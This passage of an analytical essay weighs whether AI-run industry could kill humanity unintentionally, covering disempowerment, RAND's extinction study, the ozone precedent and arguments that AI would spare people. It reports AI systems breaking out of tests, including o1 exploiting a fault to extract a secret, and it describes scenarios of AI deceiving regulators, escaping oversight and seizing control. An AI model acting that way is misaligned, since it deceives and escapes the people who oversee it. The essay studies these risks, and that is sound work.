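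The damage would come from factories releasing pollution faster than the environment can break it down. If a lake can break down 10 tonnes of a chemical each year and factories release 5, nothing builds up. If the factories release 20 and the lake's capacity stays the same, 10 tonnes accumulate every year. The experiment probably overstates how abrupt the change would be, because a furnace doesn't melt steel any faster when its designer thinks faster. Pollution would rise as the fast thinkers built more furnaces. That would take time, but perhaps not enough for the half of humanity still thinking at the old speed to respond.

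Critch and Krueger's real-world example of fast systems interacting badly is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Competing traders' algorithms produced one of the most dramatic falls in the history of financial markets. Share prices can recover within a day, but polluted groundwater can take decades to recover.

### How people would lose their influence

People currently influence industry as workers, customers and voters. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could weaken their influence in all three roles without any sudden seizure of power. Some of that influence is explicit, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but much of it exists because institutions need people to function. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably healthy and cooperative even if its leaders do not care about them.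 If AI systems did the work and generated the revenue, the government would no longer have that reason to look after them.

Explicit forms of influence would then weaken too. A boycott does little to a mining company whose customers are other machines. Citizens could still vote for clean water, but a government that depended on revenue from automated industry would be reluctant to enforce the result. Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses of influence in one area to cause losses in others, since economic power can shape political decisions and people's beliefs. For example, an owner of automated mines could pay for campaigns against pollution limits.

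Critch and Krueger imagine idealistic founders setting up autonomous corporations to make finance or manufacturing more efficient, while other autonomous corporations take up mining, oil drilling and forestry. If some combination of them could sustain and expand an economy without people, people would end up with nothing to bargain with, and no single team would be responsible for the result. Critch and Krueger think the machine economy's waste and resource use would then endanger people unless the leading corporations coordinated to provide something like welfare payments and environmental protection for people who contributed nothing to output.

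People who lose their economic importance can still have some power. Retired people, children and many disabled people produce little that is sold, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they or their relatives vote. People who owned the automated companies could also direct them without doing any work. Disempowerment requires both voting and ownership to fail as forms of control, which happens in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario when robots become the majority of voters and few people still own machines.

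### The claim that prevention is impossible

Critch thinks these problems are tractable. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who has written popular versions of Landry's work, argue that they are not. Their theory, *substrate-needs convergence*, holds that any AI able to maintain itself must eventually make Earth uninhabitable for living things, whatever goals it starts with. "Substrate" means the physical material something is made of. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's work, extends the conclusion to all carbon-based life. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series on the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from such an AI is not to build it.

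*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, divides the argument into nine steps:

1. No system can completely sense, predict and control its effects on the world.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself therefore has effects that even a superintelligence can't foresee.
3. Some components will consequently come to act in ways that favour growth more than the AI intended.
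4. Natural selection favours these components, because they persist and spread better than those that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Stopping this selection would take more control than any system can have.
6. Components that serve their own spread gradually replace the rest.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines compete better than living things.
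9. The machines eventually expand until all biological life dies as a side effect.

In *the convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen illustrates the seventh step with silicon, which must be heated above 1,400 °C to melt, although finished chips run best when very cold. Human bodies need to stay close to room temperature throughout their lives. He reports Landry's estimate that selection among machines would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. Ellen expects fast change because factories can produce new hardware in days or months, whereas people take decades to reproduce, and because machines could adapt existing software instead of evolving every function from nothing. He gives no calculation that leads to 500 years.

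The silicon example is weak evidence for the conclusion. A furnace needs to be hot only on the inside, and people already live near factories that melt silicon. Ellen accepts that machines can measure and control temperature. He is more worried about countless subtler conditions that no control system would track, but he doesn't identify them, so it is hard to judge whether they would be fatal.

The theory is a minority view even among people who think AI could cause human extinction. Most of them think making AI safe is very difficult, while Landry and Ellen claim to show that it is impossible in principle. The nine-step summary argues only that the theory is plausible and takes no position on whether it is true.

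Much of the dispute is about the fifth step, which several readers of the summary called the crux. One objected that small errors need not add up to a catastrophe, because engineers run complicated systems with very low failure rates and use backups to cancel errors as they occur. A defender of the theory pointed to the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight, even though two earlier crashes should have led to better checks. But after a panel comes off, inspectors can examine every similar aircraft. The example shows that control sometimes fails. For the theory to be right, failures must keep accumulating in a harmful direction despite every attempt to correct them. When another reader asked for a link to the proof of this step, a proponent replied that people first had to understand the argument's overall shape. Until others can check such a proof, there is little reason to accept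 that prevention is impossible.

Another objection is that planning works much faster than natural selection. A commenter on Ellen's post suggested that many copies of an AI could check each other's software and switch off any copy that had changed, which would leave selection almost no variation to act on. Ellen replied that such checks can catch a corrupted bit but not a false belief in a neural network or the combined effects of many factories. His reply is reasonable for machinery that keeps learning and rebuilding itself, but much less convincing for an AI that deliberately keeps its design fixed.

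A reader of Ellen's longer post, *The Control Problem*, asked why machines couldn't leave Earth alone and build elsewhere in the solar system. Ellen answered that even if some left, others would stay, and selection would favour those that used the resources nearby. The reader then asked why India's Hindu majority had never accepted eating cattle, despite the obvious incentive. If people can hold back for generations, a superintelligence might do so for far longer. Ellen rejected the comparison because humans are not self-sufficient machines, but that does not explain why machines would be worse at restraint. The reader still thought the theory valuable as a plausible scenario, in which machines' lasting physical needs matter more in the long run than their initial goals. That weaker version fits well with Critch's stories and leaves room for people to intervene.

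### Whether the law would stop it

Most countries have laws against poisoning rivers and air, and a company would have to obey them whether people or AI systems ran it. Critch's stories contain two replies to this objection. In the main story, lawsuits fail because the companies provide so many cheap goods that nobody can show harm. He mentions the consumer welfare standard, under which courts judge whether companies are abusing market power largely by the effect on buyers. But this standard belongs to competition law. Pollution laws can limit what a factory releases no matter how cheap its products are, so the reply does not explain why environmental regulators would fail.

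His other reply is more persuasive. In the version where banks keep up, governments do respond, by demanding detailed reports on what the companies spend and how it benefits society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their exports and incomes boom. Stricter countries either loosen their rules too or lose importance. When people finally ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

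This reply assumes that industry can move easily to wherever the rules are loosest. A data centre can often be built in another country, but a mine has to be where the ore is. How far the damage travels also matters. A country that protects its own rivers benefits even if its neighbours do not protect theirs, but a country that limits its waste heat is still affected by heat from countries that don't. Strict countries can also tax goods made under loose rules, which works as long as producers still want to sell to their people.

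Critch cites policy research showing that competition between countries has sometimes pushed standards up, or towards the middle, and that the pattern is likely to differ between industries. Critch and Krueger mention the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a reason for optimism. Critch also supports a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for regulators to compete in a market of their own, so that regulation might develop as quickly as the technology.

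The timing of laws may matter more than their content. A government can fine automated companies or cut off their power while they still need human workers, customers and permits. If it waits until they can supply and defend themselves, it may be unable to enforce the same laws. In Critch's stories, goods get cheaper and exports grow during the years when governments could still act, so few voters would want them to.

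## The case that it could not happen by accident

Critch, Yudkowsky and Soares explain how people might lose the power to stop an industry that harms them, and they expect extinction to follow. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, doubt that it would follow so easily. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they asked whether an AI that set out to kill everyone could succeed. They found that it might, though only with great difficulty, and concluded that AI could not cause human extinction unintentionally.

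### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by finding one. Vermeer explains the hypothesis in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), saying that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed across the planet". The team counted only the death of every human as extinction. A disaster that ended civilisation but left a few thousand people did not qualify, because a group that size could eventually revive the species. They also set aside whether an AI would want to kill people and asked only whether it could.

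The team did not think nuclear weapons could drive humans extinct. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, there would be too few to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team did not rule out extinction by disease, though it could not determine how likely that was. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

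Ordinary climate change also failed as a route to extinction, because people could move to wherever the climate was still bearable, even to the poles. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would leave no refuge. The gases would stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the team found it unclear what part AI would play.

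Bombs and infections strike particular places and people, so humanity's large, scattered population helps protect it. A long-lived greenhouse gas spreads through the whole atmosphere and warms remote islands as well as cities, so nobody has to hunt for survivors. The clearest route to extinction that RAND found is therefore a kind of damage that industry can do, and the gas warms the planet just as much if it leaks as if someone releases it to kill people.

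Ordinary warming may also be harder to manage than a gradual retreat to the poles would suggest. Luke Kemp, in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, writes that even 1.5 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels would probably activate several tipping elements, parts of the climate system that can shift abruptly once they pass a threshold. Early research suggests that one shift can set off another, and that larger and more complex ecosystems may collapse faster and more completely. Such a cascade could continue after people removed its original cause, which would make an accident harder to undo. This does not show that the last refuges would disappear, so RAND's finding about ordinary warming may still be right.

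### Why RAND rules out an accident

Vermeer writes that none of the team's scenarios "could happen by accident". In the report's words, as quoted by The Sociable, extinction "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". For the gases, The Sociable's reason is that an actor would have to hide production on the necessary scale from human observers, and an actor who hides something for that long must be following a plan.

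The argument has some force, because someone would have to build the chemical plants, supply them with raw materials and release the gases while scientists were measuring them in the air. A producer would also ordinarily have little reason to release so much, since it can't sell gas that it vents. Some would escape anyway as an AI-run industry grew, because chip factories use several of these gases to etch circuits and clean equipment. But at today's scale the leaks are far too small to make the planet unlivable, and if they grew, people would have time to notice.

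But an AI could hide emissions without wanting to kill anyone. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer and warms the planet, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, although governments had reported almost no production. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. Investigators found that manufacturers had been using the banned gas to make insulating foam because it was cheap. The manufacturers deceived regulators to save money. An AI could similarly deceive people to keep its factories open, and the deaths would still be a side effect.

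The case also supports RAND in one respect, because the deception failed. Scientists detected the gas at monitoring stations, and emissions had fallen again by 2019. RAND's scenario requires more than 10,000 times as much gas as that yearly increase, which would be far harder to hide. But an AI has to hide its emissions only while people can stop them, so a prepotent AI could release the gases openly.

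RAND's scenarios all involve an AI that is trying to kill people. If even that AI would struggle, a careless industry with similar resources would presumably have no chance of killing them by accident. But RAND's AI works secretly inside an economy that people still run, whereas Critch's production web is most of the economy. Similarly, a person who wanted to poison a large lake would struggle to get enough poison without attracting attention, but a city that discharged its sewage there every day could ruin the lake without anyone wanting to.

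Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need to wipe out humanity: the objective of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep going without people. An industry that had already escaped human control would not need the objective or the deception. It would still need to run without people, and this is a real protection against accidents. If power stations depend on human crews, an industry that kills its crews soon shuts down, perhaps while people elsewhere are still alive. The protection is weaker against damage that continues after the machines stop. Waste heat ends when they do, but a gas that lasts a thousand years keeps warming the planet long after the factory that released it has closed.

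Vermeer also accepts that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities "perhaps even unintentionally". The AI would kill people on purpose, but its builders would have given it that purpose by accident. So his claim that extinction requires intent still allows for a disaster that no human intended.

### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It complains that the report gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. Its main objection is that RAND measured the wrong thing, because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone in a territory. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly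 0.01 percent of the population. It argues that an AI would likewise need only enough force or persuasion to take control. The AI could then cause extinction, if that were its goal, "by any means and over any timespan".

One reader replied that losing control doesn't make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone, and that the Observatory had changed its argument. Another asked for a concrete example of a strategy that would work. The Observatory answered that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, as has happened in many genocides, and that an AI in control would be in no hurry. It acknowledged that such scenarios are speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove them.

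The Rotterdam example shows that control can change hands with few deaths, but the Dutch regained their country five years later because foreign armies defeated the occupiers. If an AI controlled the whole planet, there would be no foreign army to defeat it. The example therefore understates what permanent loss of control would mean. However, it doesn't show that an AI could take such control, because taking over one country using a modern army and neighbouring bases is much easier than taking over every country at once.

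The Observatory writes about an AI that wants people dead, so it does not directly dispute RAND's claim about accidents. But its point about time applies to accidents too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry leaks one million tonnes of a very long-lived gas each year. After 300 years the air contains nearly 300 million tonnes, about the amount in RAND's scenario, although no single year's leak would have looked like an attempt to kill anyone. People could use those three centuries to fix the leak, but only if they still controlled the industry.

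### Whether people would lose control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). RAND asks whether a hostile AI could cause human extinction, while Narayanan and Kapoor think AI systems are unlikely to get that much power. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because a new invention has little effect until firms reorganise their work around it, and firms, workers and regulators adapt slowly.

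Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating capability from power. A system can be excellent at planning factories without having permission to build any. Even if people cannot limit a system's capability, they can limit its power by auditing and monitoring it, granting it only the permissions a task requires, and installing cut-offs that stop it if it fails. They expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work. They also doubt that anyone would put a system in charge of something important before it had proved reliable on less important tasks. An AI that would turn everything into paperclips would probably have shown that flaw in smaller tasks long before it controlled a steel industry.

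If they are right, environmental limits remain enforceable. An inspector could still visit an AI-run chemical plant, a court could fine its owner, and a government could cut off its electricity. The habitat would then be in roughly the same danger as today, from industries that people can restrain but do not always.

The argument is more convincing for a single reckless machine than for slow damage from many firms. A trial can reveal that an AI misreads instructions, but not the combined pollution of 10,000 factories that each passed their own trial. Critch's stories also describe companies giving up supervision because it loses them business, which directly challenges the expectation that supervision will become a major source of work. History supports Narayanan and Kapoor on how fast technologies spread, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that may eventually do the reorganising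 itself.

Recent events fit both views to some extent. In 2026 several AI systems broke into computers outside their tests. The Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) argues that people were responsible, because OpenAI deliberately disabled safeguards in one case and managers left systems unattended in others. It concludes that humans can control AI if they bother to. But harm caused by the inattention of the people in charge is a typical accident. The incidents suggest that people could have kept control, but also that they sometimes fail to even when they can. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do that, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, escaping oversight and resisting shutdown.

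According to the Los Angeles Times, Vermeer says predictions of extinction are better understood as "prophecies" than as forecasts, and that they all involve critical assumptions nobody can test. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor write that most forecasts people encounter come from a validated model or method, but estimates of extinction from AI do not. They would ask for evidence from a forecaster who claimed an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, and they think governments should be equally demanding before adopting costly policies. The lack of a validated model is a good reason to distrust Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent for the next decade, and an equally good reason to distrust a claim that the chance of an accident is zero. Past cases of unintended planetary change are therefore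 worth examining.

### The ozone layer

In 1928 chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, to replace the poisonous and flammable gases then used in refrigerators. CFCs seemed unusually safe because they hardly react with anything. This stability lets them drift upwards for years until they reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects the surface from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Companies had sold CFCs for more than forty years before Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the danger in 1974. Nobody had wanted to damage the ozone layer, and the people testing refrigerators had no reason to check it.

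In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which countries never regulated CFCs and similar chemicals, and production grew by 3 percent a year. In the simulation, 17 percent of the ozone present worldwide in 1980 was gone by 2020, and 67 percent by 2065. The severe losses over the poles, which are now seasonal, lasted all year. By about 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes, where much of the world's population lives.

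Ultraviolet radiation harms plants as well as people. *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young et al., 2021) estimates that without the treaty, damaged plants would have absorbed less carbon dioxide, leaving 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon in plants and soils by the end of this century. That would have added 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air and warmed the planet by 0.5 to 1 °C, on top of the warming from the CFCs. The range is wide partly because scientists don't know exactly how plants respond to such high radiation.

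Both studies describe very serious damage, but neither describes extinction. People can cover their skin or work at night, and some crops tolerate ultraviolet radiation better than others. In the simulated world, governments also let CFC production grow for decades while sunburn and crop damage steadily worsened. The studies show how much an industry can unintentionally harm the planet if nobody intervenes. They don't show whether people would intervene, and in this case people did.

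Countries signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, and 28 months after Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported in May 1985 that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply each spring. The first version required only partial cuts, which later amendments turned into a phase-out. The response was quick for diplomacy, and the industry was growing slowly enough for it to work. At 3 percent a year, an industry becomes about 1.5 times as large in 13 years. An AI-run industry that doubled every year would become about 8,000 times as large in the same time.

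The outcome also depended partly on luck, because chemists chose chlorine compounds for reasons that had nothing to do with protecting the ozone layer. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for this work, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He argued that if chemists had used bromine compounds instead, a severe ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before scientists understood the cause.

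The ozone layer is recovering because governments could stop the production of CFCs. Fairly few companies made them, substitutes were available, and the companies had to obey the law. Even so, a 2022 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme projected that ozone over Antarctica would not return to its 1980 level until around 2066. The case is good evidence that people can reverse an accident affecting the whole planet if they remain in control, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to, but not that they could do so if nobody could shut down the industry causing the damage.

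### Oxygen and lost habitats

Nothing could have shut off the source of the largest known change in Earth's atmosphere. Cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis, release oxygen as a waste product. For a long time, dissolved iron and volcanic gases reacted with the oxygen and removed it. About 2.4 billion years ago, the iron and gases could no longer remove it fast enough, and oxygen began to build up in an atmosphere that had contained almost none. It was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. It probably also destroyed methane that had been keeping the planet warm, which may have contributed to ice ages that reached the tropics.

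The cyanobacteria had no goals, so changing a planet requires neither intelligence nor intent. The case also shows how a natural buffer can hide the effects of a waste product until the buffer runs out. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because microbes leave few fossils and nobody knows how many kinds died. Some that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud, deep sediments and animals' guts. The change also probably took millions of years, so it is little guide to how people would cope with one that took decades.

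More recent extinctions are closer to the human case, because a much more powerful species caused them. The intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES estimated in 2019 that about one million animal and plant species were threatened with extinction, many within decades. As of October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature had classed about 48,600 species as threatened on its Red List, out of roughly 172,600 assessed. IPBES found that changes in land use, mainly clearing land for farming, had done the most harm to nature on land. Farmers usually clear a forest because they want the land, and the harm to the species living there is a side effect.

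These losses bear on two of RAND's three reasons for thinking humans are hard to wipe out, that we are plentiful and that we are dispersed. Large numbers are not enough to protect a species. North America probably had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century, but hunting and forest clearing had eliminated them by 1914, even though the hunters only wanted meat. Being dispersed helps against local damage, such as the loss of one forest or island, but much less against a change to the whole atmosphere.

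Adaptability is a better defence. Rats, crows and other species that can live on many foods in many places have done well on a planet transformed by humans, and people are more adaptable than any of them. Unlike other threatened species, people can also detect a danger early from satellite images, negotiate with those causing it, grow food indoors and change what their industries do. The record of extinctions therefore overstates the danger to people as long as they can act on what they notice. In the ozone case, people made factories stop producing the chemicals that caused the damage. If AI ran industry beyond human control, they would have only other methods, such as shelter and artificial food, and these would have to work for as long as the damage lasted.

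## The case that people would be spared because sparing them is cheap

If AI ran industry beyond human control, people could maintain shelters and artificial food supplies much more easily with the AI's help. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks runaway industry is more likely to kill people than a loss of sunlight, believes they might get that help. He accepts that an AI could become powerful enough to end human life. But people need so little compared with what such an AI could have that he expects even slight concern for them would usually be enough for it to spare them.

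### Christiano's reply to Soares

Christiano set out the argument in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us*. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 percent and complained that Soares had not explained why the chance was that high rather than 1 percent.

He agreed that an AI that industrialised as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill a lot of people, but he mainly wanted Soares to put numbers on how much the AI would lose by taking more care. He guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay it by about a month, and that killing people would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. If AI advanced as suddenly as MIRI's researchers expect, which he finds implausible, the delay would be only hours or days.

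A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that people would pay far more than that to preserve the environment, to see fictional characters treated well, or to show respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI with similarly varied preferences might well have one that favoured people. But with so few resources at stake, a slight dislike of people would also be enough for an AI to act on. Christiano therefore said the real crux was whether an AI would care about people at all, for or against, and that Soares had not addressed it.

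Soares conceded that he had not thought much about the question, and he considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But he did not count people as spared if the AI replaced them with an improved imitation. Similarly, humans who set out to preserve nature might also decide to end the suffering of wild animals, and the resulting animals could be very different from the original ones. His post covered only indifferent AIs, which would not devote even a trillionth of their resources to sparing people.

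Another commenter thought this restriction was misleading. The commenter argued that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the distant galaxies, so anyone who tells the public that AI will kill them should be right that it will. In the same way, the commenter said, climate activists should not claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares replied that he would call every plausible future for humanity death, except for exotic afterlives.

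### The price in sunlight and in time

An AI that enclosed the sun in energy collectors could keep Earth lit by leaving a gap. The size of the gap follows from two lengths. Earth blocks sunlight as a disc with a radius *r* of about 6,400 kilometres. At Earth's distance *d* from the sun, about 150 million kilometres, the sun's light passes through a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The disc's area is π*r*², so Earth's share of the light is

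*r*² / 4*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The AI would keep more than 99.9999999 percent of the sun's output.

Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries roughly 200,000 times as much power. Feeding people would take more than 800 gigawatts, because plants turn only a small part of the light they receive into food, but an AI could still grow enough food indoors for everyone with a small fraction of that sunlight.

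An AI that delayed would lose some of what it could reach, because the universe's accelerating expansion carries distant galaxies out of range. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "affectable universe" for the part that a civilisation could still influence (*The Edges of Our Universe*, 2021). In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimates that it shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. By waiting a month, an AI would therefore lose about one part in 60 billion of everything it could ever reach, which falls within Christiano's range.

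The one-month delay is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Suppose an AI spares Earth by building in space, where its first factories are a thousandth of the size of the industry it could have had on the ground. They need about ten doublings to catch up, which takes a month if they double every three days and ten years if they double once a year. A ten-year delay raises the share of resources the AI gives up to one part in 500 million. That is 120 times as much as for a one-month delay but still tiny, provided the AI cares as much about resources in the distant future as about resources now.

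An AI with plans beyond the solar system would lose very little by leaving a gap in its collectors for sunlight to reach Earth. The sun is one of at least 100 billion stars in the Milky Way alone, so the sunlight that reaches Earth is far less than a billionth of a billionth of the galaxy's starlight.

### Moving industry off Earth

An AI might also have its own reasons to build in space. Companies have begun to plan a small version of this. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a test satellite carrying an Nvidia data-centre chip, and Google announced Project Suncatcher, which is due to put two prototype satellites into orbit by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Its founder, Elon Musk, has described adding 100 gigawatts of computing a year by launching a million tonnes of these satellites.

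The attraction is sunlight. Google estimates that a solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground. A satellite also radiates its heat straight into space, so almost none of it warms the planet below. The fuel for the launch is a modest expense by comparison. One launch of SpaceX's largest rocket burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, which holds about 5.5 × 10¹³ joules. If the rocket carries 100 tonnes of satellites, and each tonne runs on 100 kilowatts as Musk proposes, they collect that much energy in a little over two months. (Building the satellites takes energy too, which this leaves out.)

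The plans show that industry can have reasons unrelated to kindness for leaving Earth, but also that much of it would stay behind. Google's researchers think launch prices must fall to about $200 per kilogram, perhaps by the mid-2030s, before orbiting data centres could compete on cost. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20,000 gigawatts, so even adding Musk's 100 gigawatts a year would take two centuries to match it. Factories on the ground would still make the chips, satellites and rockets from ore mined on the ground. An AI economy would probably have to grow large on Earth before it could grow mainly in space, and people's safety would depend on how soon its heat became dangerous.

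Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated how much time an AI would gain by using Earth without restraint, even boiling the oceans. He believes that fusing Earth's hydrogen would release enough energy to boil them, and that this would make sense for a technologically mature civilisation as the fastest way to grow. But he thinks it would save several years at most. His median guess was several days, with a few months plausible, depending on how fast the AI could build industry in space. He expects that the oceans won't be boiled, partly because the AI would gain so little time and partly because he thinks AIs that powerful would have learned to settle their conflicts peacefully.

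Even if the AI moved into space, that alone would not make people safe, because it would still need a reason to leave a gap in its solar collectors for sunlight to reach Earth.

### Why a low price is not enough

Yudkowsky wrote his 2024 essay on sunlight in response to people who want AI to advance as fast as possible and who argue that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He compares asking a superintelligence to leave a gap in its solar collectors for Earth to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77.18. That is the same fraction of Arnault's fortune as Earth's share of the sun's output. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he won't. Giving $77 each to random causes would use up his fortune after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are many more possible causes than that.

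The comparison refutes the claim it was written against, since wealth alone gives nobody a reason to be generous. Christiano's claim is different. He thinks an AI would quite possibly have some reason to spare people, and that even a weak reason would be enough because sparing them would take so small a share of its resources. Arnault might well pay $77 for something he liked only a little. Yudkowsky writes that the example rests almost entirely on the words "if he wanted to", so he and Christiano agree that the outcome depends on what the AI wants.

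The essay also offers evidence that AIs would go after the last sliver of sunlight instead of settling for a few gigawatts. In a security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found another fault, used it to start the program, and added a command that revealed the secret text it had been told to find. Yudkowsky argues that training a system on ever harder problems makes it this persistent by default. The test is good evidence of persistence but not of indifference, because a person can work relentlessly and still take care not to hurt an animal.

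### Reasons an AI might have to spare people

**Slight kindness.** Christiano argues that people use much more than a millionth of their resources to help creatures too weak to demand it, even though evolution was not a deliberate attempt to make people kind. AIs learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for treating people well, so he sees no reason to be confident that they would end up a million times less kind. His case is stronger if AIs have many unrelated preferences, because at least one of them is then more likely to be kind.

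*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online companion to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, defends Soares's claim that slight care is almost as hard to instil as full alignment. They argue that the hard part is getting an AI to care about the right thing, however weakly. An AI with a faint wish for free people to get what they want might grant every wish within a small energy budget, until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might scan everyone's brain and run the copies on an isolated computer, or count every living thing as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms. Its other preferences would also interfere. Many people who love nature would still redesign the parasites, and an AI that liked humans might still want to change some things about humanity.

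In 2023, two years before the book came out, Christiano argued in an exchange with Soares that helping someone without killing them does not take such precision, because a kind helper tries something else if a creature clearly hates the help. Soares said at the time that the discussion had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep and warp people instead of killing them.

The companion's examples are strong evidence against a good future but weaker evidence against survival, because in several of them people go on living in some form. A more serious problem for Christiano is that a slight kindness might have to compete with desires other than the desire for more resources. People spend money on animal welfare, but they spend vastly more on meat. An AI whose motivation was one millionth kindness and one thousandth some other wish involving human bodies or Earth's surface would act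 on the other wish.

People might trade work for their sunlight. Yudkowsky's essay uses hotdogs and buns to show how two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The more productive country needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while the other needs 10 hours for each batch. Without trade, they need 26 and 50 hours respectively to have 30 hotdogs and 30 buns each. If the more productive country swaps 30 buns for 15 of the other's hotdogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

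The productive country saves one hour in 26. If it could save two hours by seizing its neighbour's land, and had no scruples, it would do better by doing so. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work no longer paid for their hay.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, gives two reasons to expect powerful AIs to have goals that conflict with human ones. One is scarcity of this kind, and the other is that people plan to control them. If Christiano's estimates of what sparing people would require are right, scarcity gives a patient AI a fairly weak reason to harm anyone. His estimates don't weaken an AI's motive to escape control, but that motive is more likely to lead to deliberate killing than to an accident.

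An AI that had defeated humanity might still spare people because of how other powerful agents could respond. *Epistle to the Successor*, a letter addressed to a future AI, advises it to sustain the conditions for life on Earth, as a signal to possible collaborators, unless it is certain that it will always dominate. An AI might expect to meet aliens who would trade for living humans. It might also suspect that it is in a simulation run by someone who wants to see how it treats the people it has defeated. Christiano adds a more abstract version, in which an AI cooperates with distant civilisations it will never meet because it expects agents that reason as it does to do the same. Soares has said that this last idea looks like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he examines it closely.

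The aliens would also have to regret the loss of humans specifically. A reader of Greenblatt's work on the subject pointed out that kind aliens might be just as pleased with a trillion happy beings of some other sort. The reader gave all the arguments from aliens together a 5 to 10 percent chance of making an AI care. Nobody has data to check that estimate or a higher one.

An AI would need people alive for as long as its power stations depended on them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, estimates that the specialised chips AI runs on last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, and much of the necessary skill is unwritten and passed from one engineer to another. An AI that killed all the engineers before it had practised every step would risk its own survival, and people would probably notice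 it practising.

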